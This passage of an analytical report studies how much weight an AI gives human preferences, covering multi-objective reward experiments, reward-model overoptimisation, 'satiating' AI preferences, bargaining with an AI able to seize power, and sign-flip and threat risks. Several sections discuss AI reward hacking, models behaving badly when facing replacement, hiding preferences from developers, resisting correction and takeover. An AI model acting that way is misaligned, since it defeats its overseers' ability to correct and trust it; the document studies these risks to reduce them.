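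These figures also suggest that the trade-off curve bows outwards. Choosing at random between the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only systems, with the odds set to match the mixed system's average helpfulness of −1.29, would give an average harmlessness of about 0.29. The mixed system reached 0.66. Part of this advantage comes from stronger selection, since Wang and colleagues used larger weights in the last row than for either reward alone. In the 60th-percentile row, where the weights are closer to those used for the single rewards, the mixed system's harmlessness is still higher, at 0.48 compared with 0.34 for the random choice.

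Giving an objective a very small weight should generally produce different results from giving it none. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that when an agent exactly maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights, no objective can be improved further without lowering another. If an objective has zero weight, the agent may pass up improvements to it that would not lower any other objective. A very small weight on human preferences would therefore rule out pointless harm, but not harm that advances the AI's other aims.

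Conflicts between objectives may be milder in larger models. Raising all three rewards to the 80th percentile was impossible for OPT-1.3B but possible for the larger Llama2-7B-chat. Adding objectives makes it harder to improve all of them at once. When humour was added to the other two, a narrower range of weights improved every reward.

#### Weights that don't do what they say

A weighted sum is easy to apply when choosing among finished responses. When Wang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to change the model's parameters, aiming for the 70th percentile on all three rewards, helpfulness fell to −2.28. This was lower than the −2.02 it reached after training on harmlessness alone, which gave helpfulness no weight. Under their theory, the chosen weights should have raised all three rewards, so the training must have missed the optimum.

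The difficulty of each objective matters too. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. To counter this, they give the easy reward only after the hard one has reached a set level, which resembles the threshold rules that Smith and colleagues described.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem of scale in GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares a group of responses and divides the differences in total reward by their standard deviation. If two responses have total rewards of 0 and 1, the algorithm turns these into −0.71 and 0.71. It produces the same two numbers for totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response now satisfies two rewards instead of one. Liu and colleagues instead rescale each reward separately before adding them, much as variance normalisation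 does for moral theories.

*DVAO* (2026) reports tests that put a weight of 0.1 to 0.9 on accuracy and the rest on brevity or correct formatting. Liu and colleagues' method fluctuated incoherently, and two simpler methods levelled off early or became unstable. *DVAO*'s own method, which adjusts the scaling during training, gave better trade-offs. A developer who sets w = 0.05 in a training run therefore can't assume that the finished model will behave like an agent with w = 0.05.

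#### Is the conflict real?

Some trade-offs come from the training method rather than the objectives. In 2023 Ramé and colleagues introduced *rewarded soups*, a way to explore many weights with little compute by training one model for each reward and then averaging the models' parameters in different proportions. *PEO* (2025) confirms that this gives a consistent range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, but each mixture is less helpful or less harmless than the model specialised for that quality. Its own method improved on the whole range, so the loss from averaging was partly avoidable.

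The trade-off also depends on how people use the model. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes a 7B model trained to produce varied responses. The model did no better than an ordinary one when it gave a single response per prompt, but it achieved better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness when the system could pick the best of several responses.

Other conflicts may appear only when a model is close to the best it could do. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generation, points out that several rewards can rise together while a model is far from that point, but that near it, raising one often lowers another. In one of its tests, training a model only to match pictures to their captions lowered its scores for human preference. For ordinary requests, most chatbots are probably still far enough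 from their best that several rewards can rise together. In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), changing the harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 0.8 altered the tone of a reply to someone who had behaved badly, but not its core advice to apologise, listen, take responsibility and change.

Nearly all the rewards in these experiments are for things that people want, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which both belong in the human term H. The results therefore bear mainly on Armstrong's question about the balance between human preferences. They give him some support, since moderate changes in the weights often produce acceptable answers, though not in the drug example. An AI's other aims could be much further from anything people want. If it wanted paperclips, for example, it is hard to see how it could use the same matter for both paperclips and people,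 whereas a single answer can be both helpful and harmless.

### Optimising a stand-in for human preferences

Experiments with reward models can also show what happens when H differs from V. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, because measuring what people really prefer takes a great many judgements. The gold model, which represents V, labelled pairs of responses, and a proxy reward model, which represents H, learned from the labels. They then optimised language models against the proxy and tracked the gold score.

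At first both scores rise. After a certain point, the gold score stalls or falls as optimisation against the proxy continues. For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score over the original model follows the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). At twice that distance, 61 per cent of the peak gain is left. At 2.7 times that distance the gain is gone, and beyond it the model is worse than if nobody had optimised it. That last step assumes that the curve holds well past the peak.

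The penalty for straying from the original model, a second term in the objective with weight β, now looks like a safeguard. If β is zero, the AI puts full weight on the flawed H and optimizes past the peak. With the right β, it stops near the peak, so partial weight on a flawed human term can do better than full weight. But a weight on paperclips would not give this protection. The penalty works because the original model learned from human writing, so staying close to it preserves many things the proxy leaves out, similar to how Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot holds unlisted attributes still.

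Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs when developers train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model as the proxy. Using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, they fitted the same formula with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in its square root fitted about as well as the formula. Models can often win approval just by writing longer answers, but penalising length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

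#### How much does more data help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of preference data. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons between responses and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The reasoning resembles hiring from a pool of applicants. The expected quality of the best of n applicants grows roughly with the square root of ln n, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses. Beyond that, the AI is choosing among candidates it knows nothing about.

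They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With clean labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained about 95 or 96 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones, so the curve's exact form is less certain than its slow growth.

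The gain grows very slowly as data is added. If it were proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. A developer can't expect to make H safe for unlimited optimisation just by collecting more judgements of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues mention more cautious ways to use a proxy, such as combining several reward models, which earlier researchers found could reduce the damage.

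#### From a plateau to a catastrophe

Even the strongest optimisation in these tests is mild. Picking the best of n responses gives a KL divergence of about ln n − (n − 1)/n. Aouad and colleagues used up to 8,192 responses, which gives a divergence of about 8. Picking the best of all the possible settings of 1,000 railway switches would give about 692, and an AI rearranging a galaxy would have far more options than that.

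A gentle decline in a chatbot's score also does not show that a misaligned superintelligence would do only mild damage. Aouad and colleagues' model assumes that a response the data give no information about is, on average, as good as the original model's responses. An AI that optimises beyond its information therefore wastes its effort but does no worse than the original model. This assumption is reasonable for replies that a trained chatbot might have given anyway, but not for all possible arrangements of matter, almost none of which would keep a person alive. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a similar model of selection and finds that catastrophe becomes highly likely when the range of outcomes is large enough.

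The gold score is the output of a network, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that people would like the responses less. Researchers can also stop and retrain these systems, whereas the worst cases in the theory involve an AI that nobody can correct.

### Measuring the weights a model already has

In all these experiments, developers chose the objective. *Utility Engineering* (2025) instead examines what language models value by default, and whether they have coherent values that shape their decisions or merely parrot opinions. It gives a model many choices between outcomes and looks for a single utility function that explains the answers. It also tests whether the model values a lottery at the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. It reports that models' preferences become more coherent as capability increases.

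If this trend continues, it strengthens the case for describing an AI by a weighted sum, because Harsanyi's theorem applies only to agents that are coherent in this way. But coherent answers don't show that a model will act on them. A model that had learned to imitate one thoughtful person would give coherent answers about charity whether or not it cared about anyone. A better test would be whether the fitted utilities predict what a model does as an agent, when its choices have consequences and nothing in its input suggests that anyone is studying its values.

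A fitted utility function also provides exchange rates, such as how many AI systems a model would sacrifice to save one person. Such rates would be useful to the theory, because the rate at which an AI trades human value against its other aims is more stable than a weight. However, the measured rates can depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Suppose that the chance of a model choosing one outcome over another is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is the first outcome's utility minus the second's. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which many developers use to train reward models. Suppose also that saving ten times as many AI systems adds only 0.23 to an outcome's utility, and that the model is indifferent between saving one person and saving 1,000 AI systems. If a new wording makes the AI systems sound slightly more sympathetic and adds 0.5 to the utility of saving them, the chance that the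 model saves the 1,000 systems only rises from 50 to 62 per cent, but the number of systems it treats as equal to one person falls from 1,000 to about seven.

The order of the options can also distort the results. If a model always picks the first option, and researchers present each pair in both orders, it will pick each outcome half the time. The fitted utilities will then suggest that it values the two outcomes equally, even though its choices didn't depend on the outcomes at all. Researchers can detect this by comparing the answers from the two orders, and can check for effects of wording by asking the same question in many ways. If an exchange rate changes a hundredfold between reasonable wordings, it doesn't measure a preference the model would reliably act on.

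V depends most on whether a model's other aims would still be worth pursuing after the first billion stars' worth of resources. Even a stable exchange rate wouldn't show this, because choices between one person and a handful of AI systems only reveal the slope of the model's utilities at small numbers.

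## Can human preferences and an AI's other aims both be nearly satisfied?

A galaxy used for people may also serve the AI's other aims, although the calculations of resource shares assumed it would not. Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible. It could fill a galaxy with machines that do nothing else, or with happy people who love mathematics and have good computers. The second galaxy might yield slightly fewer theorems, but people would value it far more.

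### Trade-off curves

Let h be human value and a the value of the AI's other aims, each as a fraction of its maximum. For every level of h there is a highest level of a that the AI could achieve alongside it. These best pairs form a **trade-off curve**. One family of curves, which also described the conflict between pleasure and other preferences, is

h^p + a^p = 1

where p is 1 or more. The AI picks the point on the curve with the highest wh + (1 − w)a. A small step along the curve that raises h by one unit lowers a by (h/a)^(p − 1) units. The AI keeps going until the gain equals the loss:

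w = (1 − w)(h/a)^(p − 1)

h/a = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(p − 1))

A weight of 5 per cent on human preferences means odds of 1 to 19. At p = 2, h/a equals the odds, so people get about 5 per cent of the value they could have. At p = 10, h/a is the ninth root of the odds, so people get about 72 per cent, while the AI gives up 0.4 per cent of its other aims. At p = 1 the curve is a straight line and the formula doesn't apply. The aim with the smaller weight then gets nothing, as happens when two linear terms compete for resources.

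| p | What both can have at once | Human value at a weight of 5% | Human value at a weight of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 87% | 48% | 3% |
| 10 | 93% | 72% | 22% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 87% |

p measures how compatible human preferences are with the AI's other aims. If the AI gives human preferences a weight of one in a million, p must be about 21 for people to get half of what they could have had.

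These curves make small weights look good because, for any p above 1, the AI gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of human value. If even the first bit requires a real sacrifice, there is a threshold again. Suppose a galaxy of happy mathematicians provides 80 per cent of the human value it could and 95 per cent of the theorems, and both terms are linear. In each galaxy, the AI gives up 5 per cent of the theorems to gain 80 per cent of the human value. This is worthwhile only if w/(1 − w) is above 0.05/0.8. People therefore get nothing at a weight of 5 per cent, but at 6 per cent they get 80 per cent of the achievable value. An AI with a weight of one in a million would build the mathematicians' galaxy only if doing so lost less than a millionth of the theorems.

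Two aims can also be easy to reconcile when one requires very little, even if no matter serves both. For example, people might be satisfied with a few billionths of the universe.

### Trade between moral views

Groups of people with different values could take advantage of both kinds of compatibility. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people would be content with a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy within reach. Each gets a future close to the best it could hope for, even if the utilitarians began with very little.

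Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both sides think the world is a better place or that they have better met their moral obligations. In a small-scale example, Annie minds that Bob doesn't recycle and Bob minds that Annie drops litter, so Bob agrees to recycle in return for Annie no longer littering.

The other kind of compatibility comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call hybrid goods. Some people might care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom. They could fill a galaxy with beings who are both very blissful and very wise, instead of dividing it. If each group thought this was 90 per cent as good as its own ideal, each would get 90 per cent of the value it wanted, compared with 50 per cent from an even split.

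Some reasons to trade may disappear. People who all have superintelligent advisers will rarely disagree about the future, so they will have less to gain from bets like the one over the red and green cake. But they may still care about different places or different kinds of star systems, and some will be more patient or more willing to take risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to make bargains easy to find and contracts very hard to break.

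They are much less hopeful about two groups whose values are both linear and exacting. Each group wants every galaxy arranged in the one way that yields the most value by its own standard, and the two arrangements differ. If the best compromise were only 2 per cent as good as either ideal, each group would do better using its own galaxies its own way. The trade-off curve is then a straight line. If the groups bargained, each would keep roughly what it started with, but a single AI that held both aims would give everything to the one it weighted more heavily.

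Similar values can be harder to reconcile than different ones. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but serve different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so Annie and Bob have little to offer each other. Either could reach a good bargain with Claudia, perhaps by worshipping in a protected forest. Similarly, an AI that wanted imitation people would have aims much closer to ours than one that wanted cold, empty space between the galaxies, but we could live alongside the second far more easily.

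How much trade helps someone with linear values therefore depends on how many others also want the distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, that is about 1 per cent of this group. Timing also matters, because people who bargained today might settle for comfort and security and let others have the galaxies, but might want the galaxies themselves once they were very rich. A majority could also ban what a minority values most, and none of these gains from trade help if groups start to threaten one another.

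### Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

If an AI has unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, developers could also satisfy them and remove a reason for it to rebel. A proposal from early 2026 calls this *satiation* and compares such preferences to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, and a good person can feel it, but most people would steal if they had no other way to eat.

Suppose an AI wants high scores from whatever grades its work. Developers test it with gambles and find that it won't risk a guaranteed score of 1 on any gamble with more than a 1 per cent chance of a 0. They then give it a 1 after every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they catch it undermining their control. If it also wants to be trained on the score, they can compute the training update without ever deploying the updated model. Computing an update for every output would raise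 running costs by about 70 per cent.

In the weighted sum, a fully satisfied aim no longer affects the AI's choices, so the remaining aims determine them. Once its score-seeking is satisfied, an AI that is nine tenths score-seeking and one tenth genuinely helpful should behave almost as if it were wholly helpful. But if the last tenth is a wish for long-term power, the AI would behave almost like a pure power-seeker, though one unusually averse to being caught. This is the earlier case of the AI with 999 satiable aims and one linear aim. Before meeting the easily satisfied preferences, developers would need good evidence that the remaining aims are no worse.

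There is little evidence that current models have such preferences. Models do exploit flaws in grading to earn high scores (*reward hacking*), and some have acted badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Neither behavior shows that the preference behind it could be satisfied with few resources. A model might hack its rewards out of habit, or want to survive in order to pursue a much larger goal.

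The proposal also describes an informal trial with Claude Opus 4.6. In two conversations, the model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It picked the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other, and in both it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. Two conversations are weak evidence, and in the first the donation was at least as good as the alternative. A model that wanted high scores might also have hidden this because it expected its developers to disapprove.

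In April 2026, Mallen of Redwood Research suggested that developers deliberately give an AI a "spillway" motivation to channel its reward hacking. They would then know in advance which preference they had to satisfy.

Even if all of an AI's unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, satiation works only while the AI thinks developers are more likely to keep satisfying them than it is to succeed in taking over. It may distrust the developers, who control nearly everything it sees, or overestimate its own chances. Training it to work hard despite the guaranteed reward could also make it harder to satisfy, much as people get used to a higher salary. The people who proposed satiation don't expect it to restrain a superintelligence indefinitely.

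Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have limited wants in the first place. Its example is an AI for which x dollars' worth of resources has a utility of

1 − exp(−0.01x)

This is the curve for satiable value again, with dollars in place of galaxies. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people would honour a promise of payment. If it valued resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe even if it were certain they would keep the promise, and about 98 per cent at these odds. With this curve, about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day. If the constant were 10,000 times smaller, $3.94 million would be enough.

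The result depends on the one-point gap between the two probabilities. If the AI thought it was as likely to get paid as to succeed at takeover, no finite payment would be enough, because even a vast one could at best match what it would gain from takeover. Making the AI still more cautious creates a different problem, since it might prefer a near-certain chance to steal $10. In early experiments by the same researchers, caution learned on small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But researchers can't test a model on a real chance to take over the world.

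### What people could get from a settlement

An AI that was confident of winning a war might still prefer to negotiate, because both sides would lose less by settling than by fighting. Some people who want faster AI progress find this reassuring, but they are assuming that capable parties will reach a settlement, which *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) disputes. Intelligent agents can fail to cooperate if they can't make credible promises, have different ideas of fairness or misjudge each other's strength.

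Suppose people and the AI do reach a deal. Neither side will accept less than it could get without one, so people can get at most what the AI would lose by acting without their agreement. If getting rid of people would use up a ten-thousandth of the AI's resources, it will give them up to that much instead. A ten-thousandth of the reachable universe is two million galaxies. But the AI would start with only the Earth, and a ten-thousandth of the Earth is far too little. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, eight billion people would take up about 4 per cent of the land. People would need the AI to give them much more than their bargaining position could get them, at the time when it most wanted resources for its own growth.

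Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, includes people's usefulness in the calculation. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, and γ the fraction it would lose in a conflict with them. With a deal that leaves people a share x of the resources, the AI produces 1 − x. Without one it gets θ − γ. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore accepts a deal only if

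x < 1 − θ + γ

If an AI would lose 30 per cent of its output without human workers and another 5 per cent in a conflict, people can get up to 35 per cent of the resources. Once the AI no longer needs the workers, people's maximum share falls to 5 per cent. If its output then grows a thousandfold while people can do no more damage than before, that maximum falls to 0.005 per cent.

Mohseni asks whether people would be at least as well off as before AI, a much lower standard than the best feasible future. If AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, people need only a tenth of those resources to meet this standard. In the example, people can be better off than before only while the AI needs their work.

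Competition between AIs for human workers doesn't raise the limit, since no AI will bid more than the value the workers add. Most people would get less than that, because workers who can replace one another undercut each other until they earn no more than they would without a deal. Only a group that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips, keeps its bargaining power, and the rest of humanity then depends on how that group treats them.

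Mohseni accepts that an AI with no use for people might leave them alone if it can get everything it wants without taking what they have, but an AI with insatiable aims would also want their land and energy. It would also struggle to promise credibly to respect people later, because its growing power would make the promise easier to break. People who foresee this may prefer to halt its development, even when both sides would do better if they could trust each other. Mohseni therefore suggests building ways to hold AIs to such promises while people can still stop them.

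### Power and care as sources of weight

The model also gives each side some bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. As in Nash's theory, bargaining power works like a weight in a weighted product, but it applies only to what is left to negotiate. Suppose people have 5 per cent of the bargaining power, value resources linearly and would have nothing without a deal. In the first example, they get 5 per cent of the 35 per cent, or 1.75 per cent of all resources, if that is enough to keep them working. In the last example, they get 2.5 millionths of all resources.

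An AI that cares about people might help them even if they had nothing to offer, but there seems to be disagreement about how much it would need to care. Mohseni finds that if an AI doesn't need people and has insatiable goals, the weight it must give them approaches 1 as it becomes more capable. Earlier in this report, a weight of a few billionths was enough when human value was satiable and the AI's other aims were linear.

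Most of the difference comes from the units. Let κ be the number of paperclips the AI could make from all its resources, and let human value be 1 − exp(−x/k), where x is the share of resources that goes to people and k is a billionth. In Mohseni's model, an AI with all the bargaining power keeps people at their old standard of living only if the weight it gives their preferences, expressed as odds, is above about 2.7 × κ × k. If κ is a trillion, this requires a weight of 99.96 per cent. If we instead measure paperclips on a scale from 0 to 1, the same AI has a weight of about three billionths.

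The units are only part of the explanation. If an AI treats human wellbeing as worth a fixed number of paperclips, it has more reason to take the matter people use as it learns to make more paperclips from each tonne. People stay safe only if the amount of matter they need falls about as fast as the amount needed per paperclip. Mohseni agrees that in that case the required weight would no longer approach 1, but points out that people will always need some land, food and energy.

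People may also want to keep the power to correct the AI, which can create a conflict even when the AI's own aim is satiable. If people changed the AI's goals, its original aim might no longer be satisfied. In an extension of the model, suppose people put half their weight on control and would certainly use full control to correct the AI. The AI then accepts correction only if it puts a weight of at least two thirds on human preferences, however few resources its own goal requires. People might reduce the conflict by promising to keep satisfying that goal after any correction, if the AI believed them.

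Several AIs that each care a little about human preferences could do much more for people than one such AI. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that when many people share a weak moral preference and have stronger selfish ones, they may all gain by agreeing to fund the moral one. Suppose a hundred AIs each control a hundredth of the universe, and each puts 5 per cent of its weight on human value and 95 per cent on a private project, with both terms linear in resources. If every AI spends its resources on its own project, each gets a utility of 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.0095. If they all give everything to people, each gets 0.05, about five times as much. A single AI with the same weights and control of the whole universe would give people nothing, because it would get 0.95 from its own project and only 0.05 from helping people.

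But each of the hundred would do even better if it kept its own share while the other 99 gave theirs away. Mohseni shows that without an agreement, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more than it does has already given all it has. So the hundred need an enforceable pact. They also need different private projects, because a hundred copies of one model that all wanted the same paperclips would each get 0.95 by keeping everything and would have no reason to make the pact.

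## Can a partial weight be worse than none?

A partially aligned AI could be worse for people than an indifferent one, because a future can have negative value. In the calculations so far, the worst outcome of partial alignment was zero, which is also what people get from an indifferent AI. An indifferent AI has little reason to keep people alive once it no longer needs them. An AI that cares about them in a distorted way may keep them alive, or create minds like theirs, and give them lives worse than not existing. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions an AI that preserves humanity after editing it to suit the AI's tastes.

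An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability.

### When more weight means less value

Raising the weight w never lowers the human term H, because an AI that gives H more weight has no reason to accept less of it. If H is accurate, V therefore never falls as w rises, though it may stay at zero until w reaches a threshold and then rise towards 1. But if the outcomes with a high H have a low V, raising w lowers V.

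The extreme case is an AI that has the right values with the wrong sign, so that H = −V. Suppose its other aims are linear and misery is satiable, meaning that V nearly reaches its floor of −1 when a few billionths of the universe are devoted to misery. The curve is then the one for satiable human value turned upside down, so a tiny weight that would produce a nearly ideal outcome if H were right produces a nearly worst-case one instead. V is zero up to a weight of one billionth, −0.5 at two billionths and −0.999 at one millionth.

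If bads count in proportion to resources, a tiny weight does much less harm. On one of the views in Moorhouse and MacAskill's table, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. Suppose H uses these units instead of a scale from 0 to 1. Moving all resources from the AI's other aims to misery adds 10,000w to its objective and subtracts 1 − w, so the AI does this only if w exceeds about one in ten thousand. The curve stays at zero up to that point and then drops straight to −10,000.

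Neither curve recovers at higher weights, because H stays wrong. A valley appears if the human term becomes more accurate as its weight grows, which might happen as developers got better at alignment. Let q measure their progress from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI devotes a share q of its resources to minds, and each unit of those resources produces a value that rises from −1 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1. Then

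V = q(2q − 1)

V falls from 0 to −0.125 at q = 0.25, returns to 0 at q = 0.5 and reaches 1 at q = 1. If each unit starts at −10 instead of −1, V falls to about −2.3 and doesn't return to 0 until q = 0.91. V goes negative because the formula assumes that poorly understood minds suffer, which is the point in dispute.

### The argument from near misses

Brian Tomasik argues for that assumption in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. By a near miss he means an AI whose aims are almost right but wrong in some way that matters. His argument has four steps:

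1. Human values are a tiny part of the space of possible values. Most other aims, such as making paperclips, don't call for creatures that people would sympathise with.
2. As developers move an AI from such aims towards human values, they become more likely to get the values almost right but slightly wrong.
3. An AI with almost the right values may create a great many creatures of the kind people sympathise with.
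4. A small error in its values can make those creatures' lives bad.

Some near misses would therefore contain far more suffering than a universe of paperclips, and people who promote their own values can make the future worse by the standard of those values.

The second step must fail at some point, because an AI with exactly the right values isn't a near miss. Tomasik therefore compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no tax revenue at a rate of either 0 or 100 per cent. The risk is close to zero with no alignment research, zero with perfect research, and highest somewhere in between. Whether a little more research helps depends on which side of the peak we are on, and nobody knows that. He thinks research aimed at avoiding near misses would do more good than raising or lowering the total amount of alignment research.

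The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and his two examples support it to different degrees. In *SignFlip*, an AI has a perfect representation of V, but a cosmic ray or human error reverses the sign, and the AI fills the galaxies with torment. In *MisconfiguredMinds*, people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI misunderstands what a happy mind is, so it builds brains prone to depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The second error seems more likely, but it is much less harmful for each mind because nothing in the AI's objective rewards suffering.

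A sign error is especially bad for someone whose main aim is to prevent suffering. Suppose that by default the future would contain a millionth of the suffering it could. An AI that shared this aim could remove only that millionth, while an AI with the aim reversed would create nearly all the rest. By Tomasik's simplified calculation, giving the AI this aim does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Someone who wants more paperclips doesn't have this problem, since most futures contain hardly any paperclips and a reversed AI could remove very few. Tomasik is undecided about whether this makes concern about suffering harmful overall.

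In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky makes a related argument about what an AI's design contains. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximises V needs a full description of V, and that description also identifies V's minimum. A single error could make the AI seek that minimum instead, much as a single fault could make a calculator answer −34 instead of 34. An AI that knows nothing about human values would need a much longer series of errors to end up seeking V's minimum.

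A complete and accurate human term looked best in earlier sections, but it also contains everything needed to find what people would hate most, which counts against it.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Sign errors do happen. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue text in ways that people rated highly, with a penalty for straying from the original model. While reorganising their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards low ratings while keeping its text natural. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers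 were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The penalty that can protect people from a flawed reward made this error worse, because it kept the model writing fluent text, for which the ratings were meaningful. The raters' instructions also had to name the worst kind of text to discourage it. Tomasik gives a similar example from the 2016 American presidential election, when a campaign worker typed "legitimate" while meaning to call a hacker's email illegitimate. A meaningless reply would have done no harm, but this one led to the theft of the campaign chairman's emails.

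Both cases are evidence that people make such mistakes, but not that a superintelligence would be built with one. Anyone who had read a single page of the model's output would have seen that something was wrong. Developers would probably also notice a reversed sign in a powerful AI, unless it appeared after training or the AI had a reason to hide it.

### Threats

An AI that visibly cares about people, even in exactly the right way, can put them in danger because a rival could threaten to hurt them to influence it. The rival would gain nothing from this threat if the only listener were indifferent to people. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a large number of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she then uses for something he considers worthless. Whether or not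 he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

If an AI maximizes the weighted sum and its other aims are linear, it will give up a share of resources as large as wD/(1 − w) to prevent V from falling by D. With a weight of one in a million, it would give up as many as 20,000 galaxies to save people who already have nearly everything they want, though it might be spending only 138 galaxies on them. If the threat were to reduce V to −10,000, it would give up as many as 200 million. Giving the rival resources meant for the AI's other aims takes nothing directly from people, but it rewards the rival for making threats. If the AI refuses and the rival has committed to carrying out the threat, people suffer from a threat that was made because the AI cared about them.

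Even a few carried-out threats could greatly reduce the value of the future. Forethought considers a future in which carried-out threats use 1 per cent of all resources. If bads and goods count equally, the value falls from 100 to 98 per cent, because that 1 per cent produces bad instead of an equal amount of good. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the total is 0.99 − 1, or slightly below zero.

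These figures assume that the other 99 per cent of resources produces as much good as possible. With a partially aligned AI, much less harm may be enough to cancel the good. If value is linear and people have 138 galaxies, threats carried out across another 138 galaxies would cancel their gains, even if bads count no more than goods.

If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is likely only if value has a ceiling, bads don't weigh very heavily, and we subtract bads from goods before applying the ceiling. If we instead sum goods and bads separately, and the floor is at least as far from zero as the ceiling, the future would probably reach both limits and be worth nothing at best. This seriously weakens the hope that people with satiable values could do well with a few galaxies.

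Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are willing. Laws against blackmail might help, but existing laws don't distinguish threats that destroy value from other threats, and that distinction may be hard to define. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem in depth. Public writing on it is scarce, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

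### Decoys and gaps

As a defence against threats, Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggests adding a meaningless goal to the AI's utility function, so that rivals threaten that goal instead of anything people value. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, apply this idea to agents built on language models. For example, an agent might have the goal of preventing people from burning money, which would give a rival a harmless way to threaten it.

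Yudkowsky had considered a similar decoy as a protection against both threats and sign errors. The AI would regard a piece of paper bearing a certain string of characters as the worst possible thing. If a sign error reversed its preferences, it would cover the universe with such papers, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But he expects the plan to fail because the AI would realise that nobody would write the string unless the AI dreaded it, and would therefore remove the dread from its successors. The AI would have less reason to do this if it dreaded the decoy only as much as the real harm, since removing the decoy would redirect the threat to something it considers equally bad. Such a decoy would protect less reliably against a sign error, because the AI would then find misery as attractive as the papers.

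He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. Without a full description of human values, an early AI could still do limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from examples, people could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". An AI that reversed this label would have no special reason to choose torture over killing. But such an AI couldn't give people the future they would want on reflection, since it wouldn't know what that was. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* lists research into designs that make near misses less likely among the most robust ways to reduce these risks.

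### How common and how bad would near misses be?

Near misses may be rare compared with plain success or plain failure. Yudkowsky thinks that most simple utility functions would lead an AI merely to kill everyone, and that the very worst outcomes are a narrow target, though he adds that "we sure hope so". His view is plausible for deliberate torment but less convincing for accidental suffering, because an AI can make many different mistakes when it creates a mind.

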